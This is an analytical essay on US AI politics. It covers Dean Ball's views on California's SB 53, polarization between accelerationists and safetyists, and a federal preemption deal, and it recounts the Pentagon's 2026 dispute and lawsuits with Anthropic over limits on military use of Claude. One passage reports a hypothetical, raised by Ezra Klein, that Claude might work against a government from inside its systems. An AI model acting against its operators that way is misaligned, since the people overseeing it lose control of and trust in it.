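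How Ball came to support SB 53 also fits poorly with Sacks's account. *How I Approach AI Policy*, from September 2025, explains that he had opposed SB 1047 because he was not confident enough about when AI would become dangerous, or how. He had publicly promised to change his position if models learned to reflect on their reasoning and catch their own mistakes. Then OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, and after using it for a few weeks he decided that this had happened. A fear campaign by Anthropic would not explain that change of mind, since Ball had said in advance what would persuade him and the model came from another company.

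### Negative polarization and the deal Ball proposed

Negative polarization means taking a position because the other side opposes it. Ball objected that it makes political compromise impossible and leads people to watch only the bills their enemies care about, so that worse bills pass with little debate. He wondered where the "techno-libertarians" had been while California was regulating prices, and concluded that they had been busy fighting the AI safety community.

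The second objection is fair to commentators but less fair to lobbyists, some of whom were clearly following more than SB 53. The journalist Cristiano Lima-Strong, whom Mowshowitz quotes, found that two trade groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, had each spent nearly $200,000 on lobbying the California legislature in the first half of 2025. Both worked on SB 243, on AB 1064, a stricter child safety bill that Newsom vetoed, and on many other technology bills.

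Ball said that he had made the objection about compromise before, "most recently" in a piece he did not name. He probably meant *The Future and Its Friends*, his 10 October essay about The Curve, which makes the argument without using the term "negative polarization". Ball described the accelerationists and safetyists as rivals in "an arm wrestle on the verge of becoming a fistfight", and thought they should be allies because few other people wanted radical technological change. He argued that the alliance should begin with federal preemption of problematic state AI laws.

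He had already drafted the terms. Ball (2025), in *Be It Enacted*, published on 2 October, proposed a federal law with two disclosure duties:

- Developers that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research and development would have to publish how they test for severe risks and reduce them.
- Developers whose language models have more than a set number of monthly users would have to publish a "model specification", a document setting out how they intend the model to behave and any political or other biases they have built in. They would also have to explain what they change for children and how they identify them.

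Ball used separate thresholds because the two groups of companies differ. Character.AI's companion chatbots have a great many users, but the company probably spends too little on research to fall under the safety duty. Safe Superintelligence spends heavily and plans to release nothing until it has built a superintelligence, so the public has an interest in its safety plans, but the company has no product whose behaviour it needs to explain.

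In return, for three years states could not enact AI laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health. They could still apply their general laws on consumer protection, civil rights and privacy to AI, and courts could still hold AI companies liable under the common law. States could also decide how their schools, agencies and mental health professionals use AI. The disclosure duties, unlike the ban on new state laws, would be permanent.

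The deal would have given both camps something they had already asked for. Ball based the safety duty on SB 53 and the model specification on an executive order against "woke AI" he had helped write in the White House. The deal was much narrower than the moratorium.

The ban might not have stopped the laws Ball disliked most. He included algorithmic pricing in it, presumably with bills like AB 325 in mind, but he said it would cover only laws that apply to AI developers. AB 325 applies to anyone who uses or distributes a pricing algorithm, and much of AB 853 applies to platforms and camera makers. Under the ban as Ball described it, other states could probably still have copied large parts of both.

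Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, supported the general idea. He warned in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that both camps wrongly believed they could win a fight. The accelerationists had $200 million in super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, and the safety movement was mounting an expensive defence. He expected both camps to lose influence as ordinary voters began to care about AI.

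### Whether both camps are to blame

Mowshowitz thought Ball was right about SB 53 and the dangers of negative polarization, but wrong to blame both sides equally. He argues that a faction led by Sacks and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wants no AI rules at all and is polarizing the issue on purpose. The safety side, in his view, is responding to this and trying to limit the damage, sometimes by criticizing the faction or raising money of its own.

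Mowshowitz had made the case at more length when Sacks attacked Clark. Polls show almost no partisan split on AI regulation, and many committed Trump supporters are worried about the technology. He argued that Sacks would find it easier to win over the rest of his party if Republicans came to see AI safety as a left-wing cause.

This is a plausible account of whom the attack helped, but it is weaker evidence of what Sacks intended. Mowshowitz could not see how someone in Sacks's job could fail to know that the charge was false, but people in important jobs often believe things that are convenient for them. The big accelerationist super PAC, Leading the Future, also doesn't fit well with a plan to turn AI into a party issue. According to NBC News reporting that Mowshowitz quotes, it meant to back candidates from both parties, and White House officials were annoyed about it.

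Mowshowitz also partly blamed the safety movement. In his post attacking Sacks, he wrote that early calls for very long or premature pauses in AI development, which looked crazy to outsiders, had been "a key factor in the creation of negative polarization".

Ball was less even-handed than Mowshowitz suggests. His essay opens by faulting both sides, safetyists for obsessing about super PACs and accelerationists for fretting about SB 53. This pairing is unfair, since a campaign fund aimed at your political allies is a better reason to worry than a mild disclosure law. But at the end Ball criticises only the libertarians, for fighting "their perceived enemies" while California passed worse laws. That week he also criticised people on the same side in Washington for dismissing incident reporting as "doomer-coded". His point about neglected bills holds whoever started the quarrel, because AB 325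 got little attention.

Ball does not answer the charge that someone is deliberately polarizing AI policy. He writes that it "seems to be negatively polarizing", as if this were happening by itself. This matters because his compromise assumes that both camps prefer a deal to a fight. If one of them gains from the fight, reasonable terms won't be enough. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #143* (2025), the White House made an all-out push in November 2025 to preempt state AI laws without proposing any substantive federal framework. It asked for the half of Ball's deal that accelerationists wanted and left out the half meant for safetyists. That fits Mowshowitz's account better than Ball's, although an administration that thought it could win without a compromise might have done the same.

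## The administration's treatment of Anthropic as Ball sees it

In the same autumn as Sacks's post, the Pentagon began a separate dispute with Anthropic over how the military could use Claude. By March 2026 that dispute had become far more serious than the one with Sacks, and Ball was attacking the government he had worked for.

A government that dislikes a company can criticise it, stop buying from it, or use state power to damage it. Ball objects to the last of these. He told Ezra Klein, in The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic* (2026), that it was "perfectly fine" for officials to say they wanted Anthropic nowhere in their systems and to tell everybody that nobody should use its models. By that standard, Sacks was entitled to publish his post, however thin his evidence, because it only criticised Anthropic and attached no penalty. Ball himself has not applied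 this standard to Sacks.

In an episode of Russ Roberts's economics podcast EconTalk recorded on 12 March, Ball mentioned Anthropic's allegation that officials were calling its customers and urging them to leave (transcript in Hoover Institution, 2026). He called this "jawboning", or informal pressure, and pointed out that it is very hard to sue over. He didn't explain how such a call differs from the public warning he had told Klein was fine, though a customer that depends on government contracts might feel threatened by either.

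### The contract and the ultimatum

According to Ball, the Department of Defense first agreed to use Claude for classified work in the summer of 2024, under President Biden. The contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons, which find, track and kill a target with no human involved. The Trump administration kept both restrictions when it expanded the deal in July 2025. Ball was still in the White House then, but he says he had no part in it.

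The department, by then calling itself the Department of War, changed its mind that autumn. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. While discussing a new deployment of Claude, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Ball attributes the change to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who he says reviewed the contract and decided that the department could not accept the restrictions.

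Amodei explained the company's position to Michael in a series of emails. He wrote that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written with AI surveillance in mind.

Ball agrees with him about the law. A weather app may sell its users' locations, and an agency that buys and analyses such data is often not conducting "surveillance" as national security law defines it. Most people have been protected because the government lacks the staff to look at them. Ball remembered one intelligence agency estimating that it would need eight million analysts to process everything it collects in a year, and AI could do much of that work. Klein understood that the talks finally broke down over this issue, when Michael asked Amodei to delete a clause that stopped the department from using Claude on commercial data collected in bulk.

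Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, which can exclude the supplier from defense contracting. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later observed that the second threat implied Anthropic was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a danger.

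Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. Late that night, Michael wrote on X that Amodei had a "God-complex" and wanted to personally control the US military (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation and said that military contractors could not do any business with Anthropic.

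The designation that followed in early March was narrower. Ball told Roberts that it barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the department but let them use it for other things.

### Why Ball accepts refusal and rejects punishment

On the day of the deadline, Ball told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he thought the department should cancel the contract, and that "going on a jihad against Anthropic" was another level of escalation. Gizmodo's *‘Corporate Murder’* quotes a post in which he called Hegseth's plan "attempted corporate murder" and said he could not recommend that anyone invest in American AI or start an AI company in the United States.

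Ball made the full argument in *Clawed*, an essay published in Hyperdimensional on 2 March. It begins with his father's death, which he uses as a metaphor for the decline of the American republic over several decades and under both parties. The part about Anthropic reads more like a procurement memo, and Ball starts it by granting that the administration has a point.

Ball says defense contracts routinely limit what the military may do, though he grants that it sounds wrong for a private company to set such limits. A satellite internet provider may exclude certain countries, and a manufacturer may certify a fighter jet only for certain conditions. Anthropic's position on autonomous weapons partly resembles the jet certification, since the company was saying that today's models are not good enough for them.

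Ball admitted that the resemblance is imperfect. A manufacturer that hasn't certified a jet above some altitude is describing the jet, but one that forbids the air force to fly it higher is making policy. He thought Anthropic's terms felt more like policy, and that the military probably shouldn't accept such terms and companies shouldn't propose them. But two administrations had accepted Anthropic's, so he thought nobody could honestly call them a wild departure from normal contracting.

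Ball identified two practical worries for the government: Anthropic might withdraw Claude in the middle of an operation, and its terms might reach the department indirectly, through a contractor whose product relied on Claude. To address the first, he suggested, the department could cancel its own contract and say publicly why. To address the second, it could then write a procurement rule that barred contractors on classified systems from accepting policy restrictions from their suppliers and gave suppliers a fixed time to waive them. If Anthropic still refused, it would lose all the classified work.

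Hegseth's threat went much further. Anthropic depends on companies that also sell to the military for chips and rented computing power, and Nvidia, Google and Amazon are among its largest investors. If none of these companies could do business with Anthropic, it might not survive. Ball doubted that Hegseth had the legal power to carry out the threat, but thought the threat alone showed every company that it had to accept the government's terms or lose its business.

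He saw this as an attack on private property. To illustrate, he imagined the military asking Google for everyone's individual search records and threatening to designate the company a supply chain risk if it objected. Google would be paid, but it could not set terms or refuse to sell.

In the interviews Ball put more weight on free speech. He told Klein that deciding what an AI system values is a political and philosophical act, so a government that destroys a company for making the wrong choice is punishing it for its views. He called that "fascism" and said that destroying Anthropic would be "a kind of political assassination".

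Klein offered Ball a better defence of the designation than most officials had. If Anthropic trains Claude to care about democratic values and a future government tries to overturn an election, Claude might work against that government from inside the government's systems. A Democratic president might have the same fear about a model from Elon Musk's xAI. Ball accepted that the problem was real, and said a government could reasonably refuse to use a model whose values it distrusted. He would even let it bar contractors from using the model in their military work. But he did not think this distrust justified ruining the company's business with its other customers.

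This reply works well against Hegseth's original threat, but less well against the narrower designation, whose practical effect is fairly close to what Ball proposed. Both would keep Claude out of sensitive military work, including work by contractors. Ball's rule would cover only classified systems, apply to every supplier, and let Anthropic back in if it changed its terms. The designation singled out one American company with a label the government had reserved for firms like China's Huawei. These are real differences, but "corporate murder" describes the threat much better than the measure that followed.

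Ball still thought the narrow version could do serious harm. He told Roberts he doubted that Microsoft would have become the company it is today if the Pentagon had barred its contractors from using Windows on military work in the early 1990s. He also expected the episode to make AI investment more expensive and foreign buyers more nervous. In *Clawed* he complained that the government had not designated DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that he described as linked to China's military.

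### The case for the government

Officials compared Claude to a tank, whose manufacturer does not tell the army what to shoot. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed the only outside brief for the government in one of the two lawsuits that followed. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the point more carefully, arguing that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the President and the public. It adds that a supplier who can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even without intending sabotage.

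Ball accepts most of this. He told Klein that it is up to political leaders, not Amodei, to decide when autonomous weapons are ready. When Roberts compared Claude to a nuclear weapon whose private maker disapproves of a war, Ball thought the analogy poor in general but fair when applied to contracts. An AI company could demand that the military use its models only in wars declared by Congress, and the United States often fights without a declaration.

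Ball also criticised Anthropic, which he thought had rushed into national security work in 2024, when Claude could not do very much. If the two restrictions mattered so much, he thought, it should have refused to sell until Congress wrote them into law. Klein objected that somebody else, probably Musk, would soon have taken the business. Ball conceded that the military would have had weaker tools in the meantime. His alternative would have let Anthropic follow its principles more strictly, but it might not have protected anyone from surveillance, particularly as he calls passing a law "increasingly a joke" in America.

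The technology analyst Ben Thompson went further than the administration's lawyers needed to, arguing in a passage Klein read out that the United States could not tolerate an AI company building a source of power independent of the government. Ball answered that every private company is independent in this sense, and that Thompson's argument leads to nationalising the AI companies, which its supporters rarely admit. He accepted that his own view also has a drawback, since it leaves extremely powerful technology in private hands for some time. He hopes that markets, liability law and competition will restrain the companies. He would rather rely on those than on the state, because the state, unlike the companies, can already use force.

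Some of the government's factual claims already looked weak in March. According to one, Michael asked Amodei whether the military could use Claude against incoming hypersonic missiles, and Amodei replied that the military would have to call Anthropic first. Klein and Ball had both heard from people who were present that this never happened. Ball also doubted the claim that Anthropic had threatened to withdraw Claude during operations, and wondered whether government lawyers would repeat it under oath.

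The department also raised doubts about its reasons when it then signed a deal with OpenAI. OpenAI said it had the same red lines and would enforce them through technical safeguards instead of contract terms. Klein asked why officials would accept a restriction built into the model after rejecting one on paper. Ball, who had not yet joined OpenAI, said OpenAI might have negotiated better, or months of bitter talks might have destroyed the department's trust in Anthropic.

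### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the department had relied on two different statutes. Ball, who had been commenting on the dispute, also took part in it by joining his think tank and others in a friend-of-the-court brief supporting the company. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the brief in the docket.

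The early rulings were split. Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on 26 March. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). The judges were reluctant to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war, and thought the financial risk to one company was small by comparison.

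On 27 August Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. By then, officials had largely abandoned the claim that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door once the military had installed it. They conceded that Claude was no riskier than comparable AI models, and argued instead that they could not trust a company that criticised them in the press. Lin noted that the department had kept negotiating after the designation, telling Anthropic "we are very close here".

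Like Ball, Lin said that the department was free to choose another supplier, but she also counted Trump's order to every federal agency among the unlawful acts. Ball holds that a government may refuse to buy from a company it distrusts, and he says little about its motive. Under Lin's ruling, even a refusal to buy can be illegal if officials mean it to punish criticism.

The Washington court reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, did not think the law treated a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. Hegseth celebrated on X, though Lin's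 ruling against the parallel designation remained in effect.

The appeals court majority let the government use a version of this power against an American company. That is a problem for Ball's claim in *Clawed* that the government could use it only against companies controlled by foreign adversaries. In the interviews he said "typically", which is easier to defend. He had better support for doubting Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings, which Lin found had exceeded Hegseth's authority.

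Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. He noted that the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### How the tech right sees the safety movement

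Klein said the administration's hostility to AI safety people had surprised him. Ball replied that many of the administration's newer supporters in technology, a group Klein calls the "tech right", believe effective altruists are evil, hungry for power and willing to stop at nothing. He said these supporters see effective altruists as "cultists" and "freaks" whom somebody has to destroy.

Ball was reporting this view, and he doesn't share it. He has "superstark disagreements" with effective altruists and AI safety researchers, and thinks many of them have been naive about politics and damaged their own cause. But he credits them with telling an inconvenient truth about what the AI companies are building. He thinks people hate the safety movement mainly because they recoil from taking AI that seriously.

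Klein didn't think this explained everyone. He named Musk, Marc Andreessen and Sacks as people who believe very powerful AI is possible and still want to build it fast. This is a good objection, because someone who expects superintelligence can hardly be attacking Anthropic out of a refusal to think about it. Ball didn't really answer it, but he agreed that the split was not between left and right, and joked that Anthropic was the most accelerationist company of all.

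Ball did not name Sacks in that conversation, and neither man mentioned the October 2025 dispute. Sacks and effective altruism do not come up in the interview with Roberts. Ball's description may well fit some of the people who cheered Sacks's post, but he never said it explained the post.

### Which officials Ball blames

Ball often distinguishes between parts of the administration. He traced the contract dispute to Michael, and in *Clawed* he contrasted "the people making these decisions at DoW" with Trump's stated vision of letting American AI thrive. He told Klein that many of the people involved did not understand the larger questions they were raising. Klein had spoken to Trump officials who neither defended the designation nor wanted it.

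The contrast is generous to Trump, who had personally ordered every agency to drop Anthropic and had called its staff "nut jobs". Gizmodo found it odd that someone who had worked for Trump would take his stated vision at face value. Ball is less careful elsewhere. *Clawed* attributes the belief that AI began to level off around GPT-5, which OpenAI released in the summer of 2025, to "the Trump Administration", as though everyone in it agreed.

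The government's behavior is better evidence of division. It had given Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, and the department had recorded no supply chain concern about the company before 2 March 2026. By August, officials were discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, its newest model, in several sensitive areas, while government lawyers were still defending the designation in court. Lin took this as a sign that nobody really feared sabotage. It could also mean that some officials wanted Anthropic's technology and different officials wanted to punish the company.

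### Michael's attack on Ball

In July 2026, shortly after Ball started at OpenAI, Michael wrote on X, "Every industry/ecosystem has its supreme village idiot," and named Ball as AI's. He added that Ball overestimated his own IQ by about 40 points, Axios reported.

The exchange in which Sacks had raised regulatory capture was about Chinese AI. Ball had pointed out that several government agencies, including the Pentagon, already blocked employees from using Chinese models, and that this had sent a message to the companies they regulate. Michael answered that the bans came about through a "democratic process" and were "not some Deep State scheme".

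This does not really rebut Ball. Officials can adopt a ban properly and still make a bank or a defense contractor nervous about using the same software. Ball had also made much the same observation in *Clawed*, four months before he joined OpenAI. He wrote that no company with serious government business would use DeepSeek, because the regulatory risk was too high, even though nobody had formally designated it.
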